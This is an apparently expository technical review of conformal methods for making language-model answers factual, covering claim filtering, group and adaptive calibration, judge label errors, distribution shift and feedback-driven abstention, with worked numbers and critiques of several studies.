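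It then orders the claims from most to least likely and multiplies their probabilities one by one, stopping before the product falls below a threshold. With probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, the products are 0.99, 0.94, 0.85 and 0.51, so a threshold of 0.8 keeps three claims. If the probabilities were right and the claims independent, the product would be the probability that all the kept claims are true. The guarantee holds without either condition, because each group's threshold comes from that group's own calibration answers. A random choice at the boundary sometimes keeps one more claim, so that the filter is no stricter than necessary.

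The next table shows the share of claims each method kept, averaged over 30 trials, with 1,500 calibration and 500 test answers per dataset. ExpertQA contains questions from specialists in 32 fields, who also checked the claims.

| Dataset and target | One threshold | Cherian and colleagues, fixed level | MACI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical questions, 80% | 6% | 56% | 71% |
| Medical questions, 90% | 2% | 31% | 50% |
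| Biographies, 80% | 2% | 19% | 43% |
| Biographies, 90% | 1% | 11% | 25% |
| ExpertQA, 80% | 13% | 18% | 45% |
| ExpertQA, 90% | 13% | 17% | 15% |

Noh and colleagues grouped answers by how risky the text looked, based on features such as length or words like "always". For the riskiest medical answers, with a target of 80%, coverage was 73% with a single threshold, 78% with Cherian and colleagues' method, and 80% with MACI. Part of MACI's advantage comes from its stronger scorers. When all three methods used the same sample-agreement score at a 90% target, MACI kept 36% of the claims in the riskiest group, while Cherian and colleagues' method kept 22%.

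The ExpertQA comparison is less reliable because the single threshold had 91% coverage whether the target was 80%, 90% or 95%. With 1,500 exchangeable calibration answers, a correct procedure would not average four points below a 95% target, so tied scores or a programming fault probably affected the result.

MACI's guarantee is exact for each preset group. The printed algorithm omits the "+1" that the proof includes in the rank, but with 500 calibration answers in a group this lowers the guaranteed level only from 90% to 89.8%. Small groups are a bigger problem. Noh and colleagues also divided the answers into 24 groups, which leaves about 62 calibration answers in each if the groups are equal. Coverage was close to the target on average but varied widely between runs. The Beta distribution from the first section predicts this variation, with a standard deviation of nearly 4 percentage points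 for 62 answers and about 1.3 for 500. Merging groups with similar scores into eight clusters made coverage more stable, but the guarantee for each original group became approximate.

Stronger guarantees also leave less text. Noh and colleagues tried a method that aims for the target coverage within every group and within every range of scores. With a target of 80% on the biographies, it kept 3–11% of the claims, while MACI kept 40–45%.

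### Adapting without named groups

*Adaptive Conformal Prediction* tries to help difficult groups without needing them to be specified. It turns each prompt into 32 numbers that represent its meaning. From these, a small neural network predicts a low quantile of the uncertainty of the model's least uncertain false claim. The filter divides every claim's uncertainty by this prediction and compares the result with one threshold, calibrated on other data. If the prediction is 0.5 for a question about an invention and 0.25 for one about a landmark, a threshold of 0.8 keeps claims with uncertainty up to 0.4 for the invention and 0.2 for the landmark.

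The theorem guarantees only average coverage. It holds even if the network's predictions are poor, as long as they are positive and the network is trained on separate data. A test measured coverage by category, using 300 answers in each of eight categories and 100 random splits. The table gives the average distance from the 80% target in percentage points, followed by the lowest coverage in any category.

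| Method | Uses category labels | Mistral-7B | Gemma-3-12B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One threshold | No | 3.6 (73%) | 6.5 (65%) |
| Adaptive | No | 0.9 (79%) | 0.9 (78%) |
| Separate thresholds | Yes | 0.3 (80%) | 0.5 (79%) |
| Cherian and colleagues | Yes | 1.6 (80%) | 2.1 (81%) |

Calibrating each group separately came closest to the target, as expected when the groups are known. The method of Cherian and colleagues was further away because it was above the target everywhere, which errs on the safe side, but on Gemma's answers it also removed more claims than the other methods.

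These figures are averages over 100 splits, but a developer calibrates only once. From split to split, the adaptive method's coverage of a category typically varied by 5 to 6 points, compared with 3 to 5 for the single threshold. Testing on only about 90 answers per category accounts for roughly 4 points of either figure. The rest of the adaptive method's variation presumably comes from training the network on limited data.

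The adaptive filter also changes which answers lose claims without much reducing the total. It makes answers about landmarks more reliable, but all users still lose most of the text. With Mistral, it kept 3.7 claims per answer, about the same as the single threshold, and both methods deleted 82% of the correct claims.

### The case for an average guarantee

A guarantee on average is enough for some users. A company that processes thousands of letters with a model and loses the same amount of money on every mistake cares about the total number of mistakes, not which letters they occur in. The objection to an average guarantee is strongest when one person's questions all come from a group with a high error rate, or when mistakes in that group do more harm.

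An average guarantee also needs less calibration data than a guarantee for each group. About 1,000 checked questions give a reasonably stable threshold, whereas the same stability in each of 20 groups takes about 20,000. At α = 0.1, a group with fewer than nine calibration questions has no finite threshold. Group guarantees also require the system to assign a new question to its group before anyone knows the answer, which is easy when groups are based on the question's language but harder when they are based on its difficulty.

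A guarantee for a group is still an average over that group. "Medical questions" include both common colds and rare diseases, and coverage could be 99% for colds and 54% for rare diseases. Since the impossibility result rules out a guarantee for each single question, developers have to choose how finely to divide the questions. When the groups are few, large and known in advance, there is a strong case for calibrating each one separately. Otherwise, an adaptive threshold can keep the average guarantee and may narrow the gaps in coverage, but the developer has to measure whether it does.

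### What would settle the matter

The existing tests give little evidence of how wide the gaps are in actual use. GSM8K was divided into groups using the same verifier losses that CFC uses to set its thresholds, and MACI's main results are for the groups on which it was calibrated. The adaptive method did not receive the categories, but the prompts form clearly separate clusters by category in its representation. Real questions rarely separate so clearly, and some kinds are far more common than others.

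A better test would take a random sample of questions from a deployed system and report coverage by group, with the groups fixed before anyone sees the results. A group chosen afterwards may look badly served only by chance. Even if coverage is truly 90% in each of 20 groups, with 100 test questions per group, the lowest measured coverage will be around 84%. Measuring one group's coverage to within 2 percentage points takes about 860 checked answers.

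The test should also measure the length of the sets or the share of claims kept in each group, since a method can reach its target in a hard group by deleting every claim. If a single threshold stayed within two or three points of the target in every group that matters, separate calibration would hardly be worth the extra labels. A shortfall of 15 points, as for Gemma's answers about artworks, would justify the extra labels.

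## What counts as a correct answer, and who decides

A coverage figure, whether overall or for one group of questions, is the share of outputs that a judge accepts. The judge may be a person, a similarity measure or another language model, and the proofs assume its verdicts are correct. Mohri and Hashimoto require only that the judge accept an empty answer. A judge that accepted everything would meet this condition, and every output would count as "correct".

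### How the judge's errors enter the guarantee

Calibration ensures that the judge would reject a new output with probability at most α. Every false output is either one that the judge would reject or one that it would wrongly accept, so

P(false) = P(false and rejected) + P(false and accepted) ≤ α + ε,

where ε is the probability that an output is false and the judge accepts it. With α = 0.10 and 4% of all outputs wrongly accepted, the guarantee weakens from 90% to 86%. This bound assumes the worst, namely that everything the judge rejects really is false. If another 3% of outputs are true but rejected, the failure rate is at most 0.10 − 0.03 + 0.04 = 11%.

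The 4% is a share of whole outputs, and this share can be much larger than the judge's error rate on single claims. Suppose 1% of the claims left after filtering are false claims that the judge would accept, and these errors are independent. An answer with ten claims then contains at least one such claim with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%, so a 90% guarantee falls to about 80%. Abstention also raises the error rate among the answers users receive. If a system answers half of all questions, wrongly accepted answers to 4% of all questions make up 8% of the answers given.

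### How the main studies label answers

Some of the disagreement between judges is about what the user wants, so more checking cannot resolve it. Mohri and Hashimoto's rule accepts subjective claims but rejects unverifiable ones, so a biography can keep the opinion that someone is "best known" for one job and lose a true birth date that a search does not confirm. The result also depends on the reference, which they allow to be the Wikipedia pages on a subject or everything that Google can find. A true claim may fail against the Wikipedia pages and pass against the Google results.

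The researchers labelled the answers themselves because they distrusted crowd workers' labels. They finished before running any experiments, so the results could not influence how they judged borderline answers. This was practical because they had only 150 answers to label. Larger studies usually use a program instead.

Li and colleagues accepted an answer if a model rated its similarity to the reference answer above 0.7, then repeated the tests with cutoffs of 0.5 and 0.6. A stricter cutoff generally raises the minimum achievable risk, because fewer questions have an acceptable answer among the samples. A user who can't meet a target risk at 0.7 might therefore meet it at 0.5, even though the answers are no better. For target risks above the minimum, coverage generally met the target at all three cutoffs. The theorem implies this for any judge, so the result isn't evidence for one cutoff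 over another.

Azizi accepted an answer if it passed any of several tests. One test requires the answer and the reference to share more than a quarter of their combined distinct words, so "released on 25 December 2007" matches the reference "25 December 2008" because they share two of six words. Azizi acknowledges that the rule can accept wrong answers and miss correct paraphrases.

The choice of encoder, the model that turns sentences into vectors for comparison, can matter even more. Azizi kept the same Qwen3-8B answers and changed only the encoder, which is used both to group the answers and to match them to the reference. The table shows the sampling ceiling for each encoder.

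| Encoder | TriviaQA | AmbigQA | PopQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 (used in the main tests) | 78% | 67% | 54% |
| all-MiniLM-L12-v2 | 75% | 67% | 52% |
| bge-large-en-v1.5 | 94% | 88% | 76% |
| e5-large-v2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With the last encoder, the sets contained one answer on average and coverage was 100% on all three datasets. Azizi calls this seemingly perfect result degenerate because, at the cutoff used, the encoder treats different answers as the same.

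Azizi used a second model to audit only the apparent failures, so the audit could raise the measured ceiling but never lower it. The second model did not review the accepted answers, which is where errors weaken the guarantee.

In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied claim filtering for models that receive a reference text with each question. They used gpt-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, to split answers into claims, label the claims and merge those left after filtering. To check the labels, two graduate students independently judged 200 claims from biographies. The model's labels matched one student's on 76.5% of the claims and the other's on 77.0%, while the two students' labels matched on 73.0%.

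Chen and colleagues conclude that the model performs on a par with a single human annotator. The figures support that, but they also show that a single human annotator is unreliable. The students disagreed on 54 of the 200 claims. At that rate, if disagreements were independent, they would differ about at least one claim in 79% of answers with five claims. The agreement rates also do not show whether the model mostly rejects claims that a student accepted, which would make the filter too cautious, or mostly accepts claims that a student rejected, which would make the filter let through more errors than the target allows.

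In several of the experiments, gpt-5-nano also wrote the answers, and for the mathematics problems it wrote the background notes used as the reference text. The same misunderstanding could therefore appear in the notes, the answer and the label, and the measured coverage would not reveal it.

### Label errors that make a method cautious or unsafe

In the earlier example of claim filtering, the highest-scoring false claims in the nine calibration answers had scores ranging from 0.10 to 0.90. The threshold was the eighth-lowest score, 0.70, and the seventh was 0.55. If the judge wrongly rejects a true claim that scored 0.80 in the first answer, that answer's highest score for a rejected claim rises from 0.10 to 0.80, and the threshold rises to 0.80. The filter then deletes more than it needs to, but the output is no less reliable. If the judge instead overlooks the false claim that scored 0.70,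 and the next-highest false claim in that answer scored 0.25, the threshold drops to 0.55. New answers may then keep false claims that the correct threshold would have removed.

The judge's errors affect answer sets in the same way. If the judge rejects a correct sample, the threshold tends to loosen and the sets grow. If the judge accepts a wrong one, the sets may shrink and miss correct answers.

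Random errors in the calibration labels usually make answer sets contain the correct answer more often than the target requires. Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, calibrated an image classifier on labels from one annotator, who differed from the majority of about 50 annotators on roughly 5% of the images. With a 90% target, the sets contained the majority's label about 93% of the time.

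A simple noise model explains the increase. *Privacy-Preserving Conformal Prediction Under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) describes a correction for the case in which, with probability β, a random one of k options replaces the true label. A random option is in the set with probability equal to the average set size divided by k, so

measured coverage = (1 − β) × true coverage + β × (average set size)/k.

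If each question has four options, β = 0.1 and the sets contain two options on average, a measured coverage of 90% means a true coverage of (0.90 − 0.05)/0.9, or 94.4%. True coverage is higher than measured coverage whenever the sets contain the right option more often than they contain a randomly chosen one.

This kind of caution can make claim filtering discard many true claims. If a judge randomly rejects 5% of true claims, about 40% of answers with ten true claims will appear to contain an error, often in a claim with a high score. At α = 0.1, the threshold has to rise above most of those scores, so little text remains.

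Label errors that follow a pattern are more dangerous than random ones. Einbinder and colleagues simulated data with ten classes and changed 5% of the labels, replacing the rarest classes with the most frequent ones, which lowered coverage. They compare this to medical data in which annotators mark rare abnormal cases as normal. They also prove that, for any label noise, some score function gives lower coverage than clean labels would. They nevertheless conclude that correcting for noise is unnecessary unless the data or the noise is pathological.

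I don't think this conclusion carries over to language-model judges. A plausible false claim can receive both a high confidence score and the judge's approval, especially if the two models learned the same misconception from similar text. Such errors lower the threshold. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) lists known biases of these judges, including position bias, length bias and a preference for their own output. *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* (2025) shows how to recover the correct threshold from noisy labels when the noise level is known, but its method assumes that errors depend only on the true label, which is not the case for a judge that favours long answers.

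Einbinder and colleagues also give a correction that makes no assumption about the pattern. If the noisy and true labels differ by at most ε in total variation distance (the largest difference in probability that they give to any event), the developer can calibrate at a stricter level,

α′ = α − (n/(n+1)) · ε.

Their preprint has a plus sign, which would loosen the threshold instead of tightening it. With α = 0.10 and ε = 0.04, the corrected level is about 6%. They warn that this distance is hard to estimate.

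Another approach is to measure how uncertain the judge is. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) builds conformal intervals around a judge's numerical ratings, and *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* treats the width of the prediction set as a sign of whether to trust the judge on a particular document. A developer could send the documents with wide intervals to a person. But someone still has to decide the true ratings for a sample of documents in order to calibrate the intervals.

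### Calibrating without labels

Pang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Conformal Inference*, avoid the judge for most of the procedure. They turn each of n responses into a vector of length 1 and compare it with the others. If θᵢⱼ is the angle between responses i and j, the atypicality of response i is

1 − √(Σⱼ cos² θᵢⱼ)/√n.

The score is 0 if all responses point in the same direction, and larger for a response that resembles few others. The method computes these scores within batches of responses, pools them, and sets a threshold that accepts a new response with probability at least 1 − α. The proof assumes that the batches are exchangeable and that the responses within each batch are exchangeable, but it doesn't require reference answers.

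This guarantees that the method will usually accept the next response from the same source, whether or not that response is true. In Azizi's museum example, Qwen3-8B answered Antwerp 36 times and Madrid 14 times, but never Amsterdam, the right answer. If a 51st answer had been Amsterdam, and the cosine between answers naming different cities were 0.5, the atypicality would be 0.12 for Antwerp, 0.32 for Madrid and 0.49 for Amsterdam. Tightening the threshold would therefore remove the right answer first.

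Pang and colleagues bring references back in a further step they call conformal alignment. On past batches, they measure how far each response is from the nearest reference using BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning. They then calibrate how strictly to filter by consensus, so that with probability at least 1 − α the filtered part of a new batch improves on this measure. New batches need no references. The guarantee now has some connection with correctness, but it covers only improvement. If the median distance falls from 0.8 to 0.7, the batch may pass even though most of the remaining responses are wrong.

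The theorem for this step also requires any batch that passes at one level of strictness to pass at every stricter level. An improvement in the median does not always meet this condition. Suppose three responses, ordered from least to most typical, have distances of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.6, with a median of 0.6. Removing the first lowers the median to 0.4, but removing the second as well raises it back to 0.6. Pang and colleagues report that their filter consistently reduced the severity of errors, but they had added artificial outliers to the responses. Those outliers should be easier for a consensus filter to remove than a mistake the model repeats.

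### Auditing the outputs that users see

A human audit could show how much the judge weakens a guarantee. The developer would freeze the whole system, including the threshold, and randomly sample its outputs after any filtering and merging. Specialists would check these outputs without seeing the confidence scores or the judge's verdicts. The sample must include outputs that the judge accepts, because false outputs among them count toward ε.

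Suppose the specialists check 300 outputs and find 12 that are false but accepted by the judge. The estimate of ε is 4%, but the upper limit at 95% confidence is 6.4%. With α = 0.10, the developer could state that the failure rate is at most 16.4%. Checking 3,000 outputs with the same share of errors would lower the limit on ε to about 4.6% and the limit on the failure rate to about 14.6%.

The same audit can bound the failure rate directly. If the specialists find 30 false outputs among the 300, including those the judge rejects, the upper limit is about 13%, which is tighter than 16.4%. A cheap judge is still useful for choosing the threshold from thousands of examples, but the developer's claims about the result depend on the human labels.

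If the failure rate is too high, the developer can calibrate at a smaller α, but has to repeat the audit because ε may change. For example, an answer may contain one false claim that the judge catches and another that it misses. The judge rejects this answer at the old threshold, but accepts it if the new threshold removes only the first claim, even though the second is still there.

Adding more judges does not remove the need for human labels. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) points out that a larger panel can add information but also uses up labels for calibration and validation. The human labels need checking too, given how often Chen and colleagues' students disagreed. At least two specialists should judge each output independently, and the developer should publish how often they disagree and the rule for settling disagreements. The developer should also state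 the standard in the published guarantee, for example "no claim that two specialists with access to a search engine judge to be false". If wrongly accepted outputs turn out to be well under 1% of the total, the true failure rate under a 90% guarantee will stay close to the 10% target. If they are closer to 10%, the true failure rate could be twice the target, and a better judge would help users more than a better confidence score.

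## Whether filtered answers stay factual and useful when conditions change

A human audit describes a system as it was when the specialists drew their sample. Users may later ask about new topics, the developer may replace the model, or false material may get into the answers. Any of these changes can break exchangeability, the assumption on which the guarantee depends. Even while the guarantee holds, the filter may leave too little text to be useful. Chen and colleagues, who compared a model's labels with those of two students, also studied both problems in claim filtering.

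Their tests imitated retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches for relevant documents and answers from them, but they skipped the search and gave the model a reference text from which it could answer the question. The data were biographies of 601 people with their Wikipedia pages, 1,050 MATH problems with background notes, and 1,000 Natural Questions with a passage containing the answer. They used thirteen open models from the Qwen3, Llama 3, SmolLM2 and gpt-oss families, with between 135 million and 117 billion parameters.

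### Measuring what the filter leaves

The usual measure of factuality is the share of answers in which every remaining claim is true. An empty answer contains no false claim, so a filter that deletes everything scores 100%. Chen and colleagues add four measures:

- Non-empty rate: the share of answers with at least one claim left.
- Non-vacuous factuality: the share of non-empty answers without a false claim.
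- Sufficient correctness: the share of answers with enough correct content to answer the question, as judged by gpt-5-nano.
- Conditional sufficient correctness: the number of sufficient answers after filtering, divided by the number before filtering.

The first two are related to ordinary factuality by

factuality = (1 − non-empty rate) + non-empty rate × non-vacuous factuality.

Suppose that 90 of 100 filtered answers count as factual, including 60 that are empty. Of the 40 answers with any text, 30 contain no false claims, so a user who receives text has a 75% chance that all of it is true. Joint and conditional error in abstention differ in the same way. Non-vacuous factuality doesn't measure usefulness either, since it counts a biography as factual even if it says only that its subject was born.

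The fourth measure is meant to separate the filter's losses from the model's own omissions. If 700 of 1,000 answers are sufficient before filtering and 420 afterwards, sufficient correctness is 42%. The conditional figure, which counts only the answers that were sufficient before filtering, is 60%. It can never be lower than sufficient correctness, because it divides the same count by a smaller number. The gap between the two only reflects how often the model's original answer was insufficient, but Chen and colleagues treat it as a sign that filtering largely preserves useful content. The share of sufficient answers lost to filtering is 100% minus the conditional figure, or 40% in this example.

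At high factuality targets, all the scoring methods kept few of the true claims in the biographies, and many outputs were empty. Lack of knowledge is probably not the main reason. With a Wikipedia page to work from, Qwen3-4B wrote sufficient biographies of little-known people about as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, but the filter then deleted many of the model's correct claims.

### Small scorers and large ones

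A better confidence score would let more true claims through the filter. Chen and colleagues compared 16 ways of prompting a language model to rate a claim. Asking for a number worked better than asking for true or false, and averaging several ratings helped. Step-by-step reasoning and highlighting the evidence did not help reliably. Showing the scorer the reference text raised the share of true claims kept, especially at high factuality targets.

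Larger scorers were not consistently better. Llama models improved with size, but SmolLM2 models did not, and Qwen3-0.6B preserved sufficient answers as well as Qwen3-32B did. On biographies, a 184-million-parameter entailment model, which estimates whether the whole reference text supports a claim, matched or beat the language models. On MATH, the language models kept more true claims and left fewer answers empty than the entailment model did, probably because a Wikipedia page often states a biographical fact directly, while background notes rarely contain the specific step of a calculation.

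Chen and colleagues say that the entailment model needs over 100 times less computation than the language models. Their estimates for a 1,000-token prompt and a 1,000-token reply give a factor of about 29 for gpt-oss-20b and 67 for Qwen3-8B. Averaging five ratings per claim would increase the language models' computation and could bring the factor above 100. Either way, a developer can use the entailment model to check biographies with little computation, but it may not suit mathematics.

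### Calibrating on another model's answers

A threshold is calibrated to the errors of the model that produced the calibration answers. If that model makes errors in 30% of its answers, and a third of those answers contain a false claim that scores above 0.7, then keeping only claims that score above 0.7 leaves errors in 10% of answers. If a new model makes errors in 60% of its answers, and a third of those again contain a false claim that scores above 0.7, the same threshold leaves errors in 20%.

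Chen and colleagues tested how calibrating on another model's answers affects filters for Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and SmolLM2-360M. They calibrated each filter once on 50 labelled examples from Mohri and Hashimoto's GPT-4 experiments and once on 50 examples from the model under test. With the GPT-4 examples, factuality often fell below the target, especially at high targets. For Qwen3-4B, the drop was largest on MATH. Filters using some of the entailment scores stayed on target for that model, but only by deleting most of the true claims, and they did worse with Llama-3.2-3B.

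The two calibration sets differed in more than the model. GPT-4 had answered without a reference text, and people had labelled its claims, whereas gpt-5-nano labelled the claims in the test answers. The experiment is therefore good evidence against reusing old calibration data, but it doesn't isolate the effect of changing the model. Small shortfalls also mean little with 50 calibration examples, since chance alone moves coverage by about 4 percentage points at a 90% target. It is safer to collect calibration data with the same model and scorer that users will get, as Chen and colleagues recommend.

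### False claims that look true

In the next test, the calibration data matched the model, but the test answers contained planted errors. For each dataset, gpt-5-nano rewrote true claims as plausible false ones. It then checked whether it might have produced each false claim itself, and rewrote the claim again if not. Chen and colleagues replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in each answer with these false ones.

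Factuality fell sharply as the share of planted claims rose, on all three datasets and with all three scorers. On MATH it dropped quickly even at 10%, perhaps because changing one number is enough to make a step wrong. Setting a very high target raised factuality again, but filtering then removed most of the true claims.

This is a severe test because every answer of moderate length contains planted errors. An answer with 20 true claims receives two, five or ten errors. If the filter caught each error with probability 0.95, independently of the others, it would catch them all in 90%, 77% and 60% of answers, respectively. Ordinary changes in what users ask would rarely lower factuality this much. A determined attacker could lower it further by planting false claims that the filter scores highly, whereas gpt-5-nano chose claims using its own estimate of their plausibility.

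Chen and colleagues asked whether a developer could prepare for such errors by also planting them in the calibration answers. They fixed the share of planted errors at 25% in the test answers and varied it in the calibration answers. With 10% in calibration, factuality was still far too low. With 25% it returned to the target, as the theorem predicts when the two sets are alike, and with 50% the filter became stricter still. But the non-empty rate fell steeply, most of all on MATH, because the scorers did not separate the planted claims from true ones, and a threshold high enough to remove the planted claims also removed the true ones. The developer would also have to guess the share of false claims in advance.

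All of these tests depend on a correct reference text. If the search returns an outdated or falsified document, an entailment model will give a high score to a false claim that the document supports, and a judge who relies on the same document will accept the claim. The search therefore needs its own check, and Chen and colleagues point to TRAQ, an earlier method for answer sets that calibrates both the search and the answering step. If the search fails on at most 5% of questions and the answering step on at most another 10%, at most 15% of outputs fail.

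### Reweighting the calibration questions

When only the mix of questions changes, the developer may not need new labels. *CoFact* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight to calibration questions that resemble what users are asking now. It builds on a known correction for covariate shift, a change in the inputs that leaves their relation to the labels unchanged.

Suppose an input z, meaning a prompt together with the model's answer, is r(z) times as common now as it was during calibration. Each calibration answer keeps its score from basic claim filtering but gets a weight proportional to r(z). The new question gets its own weight and an infinite score. The threshold is the lowest score at which the weights of all scores up to and including it make up at least a share 1 − α of the total weight.

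In the earlier example, the nine calibration answers had scores from 0.10 to 0.90, and the threshold was 0.70 at α = 0.2. If the two highest scores, 0.70 and 0.90, came from medical questions, and the share of medical questions among users has risen from 20% to 40%, each medical answer has a weight of 0.4/0.2 = 2 and each other answer has a weight of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. For a new question that isn't medical, the total weight, including 0.75 for the new question itself, is 7 × 0.75 + 2 × 2 + 0.75 = 10. The scores up to 0.70 account for only 7.25, less than the required 8, so the threshold rises to 0.90.

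In practice, r(z) is unknown, so CoFact estimates it from features of the prompts and answers, without needing to know which new answers are correct. It runs several estimators at once, each restarted at a different interval (every 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on questions). Those that restart more often respond faster to changes but are less stable. CoFact combines the estimators according to how well each has done so far.

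The theorem concerns the average error rate over T questions. With n calibration answers, its distance from α is at most of the order of

max{(V/T)^(2/3), T^(−1/2)} + n^(−1/2),

where V is the sum of all the changes in the distribution from one question to the next. The proof supports only the weaker exponent of 1/3 in the first term. If V/T is 0.001, the stated term is 0.01 and the proven one is 0.1, before constants that the theorem leaves open. The result also assumes that the estimators' formula can represent the true ratio and that this ratio has an upper limit. It says nothing about short periods, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge.

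The first tests of CoFact used the medical questions and Wikipedia biographies that Cherian and colleagues had used, with a target of 90%. The simulated drift was towards longer answers in the medical data and towards less-viewed pages in the biographies, and it was gradual, periodic or random. The table shows the range over the four patterns.

| Method | Medical answers without false claims | Medical claims kept | Biographies without false claims | Biography claims kept |
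| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One threshold | 81–83% | 91% | 88% | 78% |
| Cherian and colleagues | 94–95% | 36–40% | 72–73% | 91% |
| CoFact | 89–90% | 71–72% | 90% | 75% |

CoFact came closest to the target on both datasets. But on biographies, the single threshold lost only about two points under drift, and one fixed set of weights, estimated from all the test questions in advance, did about as well as CoFact. On the medical questions, CoFact beat the fixed weights by roughly five points. It was also ahead when the drift was constant, which is odd because fixed weights should then be enough. Some of CoFact's advantage may come from removing more claims, since it kept about 71% of the medical claims and the fixed weights kept 86%.

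The 72% for Cherian and colleagues' method on biographies is also hard to explain, because their guarantee should keep the method near the target if its features capture the drift. The single threshold also kept far more claims here than in Noh and colleagues' tests on the same datasets. Different confidence scores may explain some of this, but the table's figures are more reliable for comparing its rows than for predicting how much text a user would get.

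A more realistic test used WildChat+, which Hu and colleagues built from a public collection of people's ChatGPT prompts. They sampled 1,450 prompts that Wikipedia could answer and used language models to label the claims in the answers. They calibrated on the earlier half and tested on the later half, so the topics drifted as they had in reality. A single threshold stayed below the 90% target. CoFact also fell short over the first 50 questions, but came close to the target after about 150. Each point on their curves averages about 100 consecutive questions, and chance alone moves such an average by about 3 points. The test therefore supports the claim that CoFact adapts to real drift, but shows only roughly how well.

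### Learning from users' reactions

CoFact receives no feedback on whether its new answers were right. Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, use a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on each answer to adjust an abstention threshold. The system gets no feedback on answers it withholds. They allow an adversary to choose each question after seeing all the system's earlier decisions, so their guarantee doesn't need exchangeability or even a stable source of questions.

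The ExAUL algorithm keeps a weight for each of 1,000 possible thresholds and draws one at random for each question, favouring those with large weights. It answers if the confidence score reaches the drawn threshold. It lowers the weights of thresholds that would have led to a loss. The loss is zero for a right answer, almost 1 for a wrong one, and slightly more than α for declining.

A single reaction gives information about many thresholds. If the score is 0.7 and the system answers, every threshold up to 0.7 would have given the same answer and received the same reaction. If the system declines, every threshold above 0.7 would have declined too. Lee and colleagues call this feedback unlocking. It lowers the bound on the algorithm's excess loss by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of thresholds, which is about 32 for 1,000 thresholds.

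The guarantee limits how far the number of wrong answers can exceed α times the number of answers given. Over T questions, this excess grows no faster than √T, so as a share of all questions it shrinks towards zero. With 1,000 thresholds, α = 10% and a system that answers half of the questions, the formula gives 95% confidence that at most about 20% of answers are wrong after 60,000 questions, and about 11% after 6 million. Because the guarantee covers the system's whole history, users could still see many errors in the week after a change if the system made up for them at other times.

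In the current version of the paper, Lee and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 and Llama-3.1-8B, with GPT-5.4-nano standing in for the user by comparing each answer with a reference. On 30,000 questions from Natural Questions, with a target error rate of 20%, ExAUL reduced the error rate among answers from 28% to 18% for GPT-5.4 and from 45% to 20% for Llama. Without feedback unlocking, the error rates were 25% and 34%, respectively. ExAUL also continued to perform well when the questions switched between general knowledge and medical exams, although it declined more of the medical ones.

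The target was harder to reach when most questions were difficult. In streams of 60,000 questions with a 10% target, GPT-5.4's error rate among the questions it answered was 7% when a fifth of the questions came from Natural Questions and the rest from the easier TriviaQA. With the shares reversed, it was 14%. That is within the theorem's bound, which is about 15% for a stream of this length even if the system answers every question. In a simulated conversation, the error rate after 15,000 questions was about 11% with abstention, slightly above the 10% target, compared with 19% without it.

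### The price in abstentions

ExAUL's penalties make it decline more often than its target requires. They follow Chow's rule, with a penalty of 1 for an error and about α for declining, so at the best threshold ExAUL answers only when the chance of an error is below α. Suppose α is 10%, 800 questions have high scores and a 2% error rate, and 200 have lower scores and a 15% error rate. Answering everything would produce 46 errors in 1,000 answers, well within the 10% target. But answering the 200 lower-scoring questions adds 30 to the total penalty, while declining them adds about 20, so the algorithm learns to decline them.

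Confident errors are a bigger problem. On Natural Questions, 44.5% of GPT-5.4's answers had the highest possible agreement score, and 14.8% of those were wrong. When the target error rate is below 14.8%, ExAUL therefore moves towards declining every question. This keeps the excess number of errors under control, but the few answers it still gives can have an error rate well above the target.

Lee and colleagues also treated the individual claims in longer answers as separate questions. GPT-5.4-nano wrote the answers and judged the claims, and the target error rate was 30%. ExAUL reduced the share of false claims from 48% to 25% but withheld 68% of all claims. Per 100 claims, it kept about 24 of the 52 true ones and 8 of the 48 false ones. The learner went through the same 3,528 claims five times, which a running system could not do. The bound applies to single claims, so more than 30% of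 answers with several claims could still contain an error.

### Which changes each method can handle

CoFact can adjust only to changes that appear in the features of the prompts and answers, while ExAUL can adjust to any change that appears in the feedback.

| Change | CoFact | ExAUL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Users ask a different mix of questions | Yes, on average, if the features capture the change | Yes, in the long run |
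| The developer replaces the model | Only if the new answers resemble the old ones and are equally reliable | Yes, in the long run, after a period of errors or extra refusals |
| A fact changes, so an old answer becomes wrong | No | Only if users know that it has changed |
| False claims look true | No | Only if users notice them |

A new model is a difficult case for CoFact. An answer's truth doesn't depend on which model wrote it, so in principle a new model only changes the mix of answers, but CoFact uses only a summary of each answer. For the simulated medical drift, the summary included the answer's length and the probability the model gave it. Two models can write answers of equal length and probability even though one is wrong twice as often, and no reweighting of the old answers would reveal this. A new model may also make errors that the old one never made, and the calibration set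 would then have no examples of them to give more weight to. Hu and colleagues did not test a change of model or planted false claims.

ExAUL's theorem still holds if the model is replaced, because it covers any sequence of losses. In the closest test to this, Lee and colleagues replaced the confidence score halfway through. The error was not always below the target after 30,000 questions, but it came closer to the target over 180,000. A busy service might receive that many questions in a day, but a hospital department might take years to receive them.

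Another weakness of ExAUL is that it needs a verdict on every answer it gives, and many users never rate answers. Those who do often asked because they didn't know the answer, so they may approve a plausible mistake. Lee and colleagues tested the effect of flipping verdicts at random, with a target error rate of 20%. When they flipped up to 10% of the verdicts, the error rate among the answers given was at most 0.8 percentage points above the target. When they flipped 20%, it was at most 2.9 points above. However, if users systematically approve false claims that look true, the algorithm learns to give more of them. The guarantee then limits how often users reject answers, not how often the answers are false, and the same problem occurs with a lenient judge.

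### What a test in a running system should measure

Chen and colleagues used benchmarks, WildChat+ contains recorded prompts, and Lee and colleagues used language models to play the users in their conversations, so none of these three studies observed a system in use. The studies' medical evidence comes from benchmark and exam questions, so it does not show how the methods would perform with patients or clinicians.

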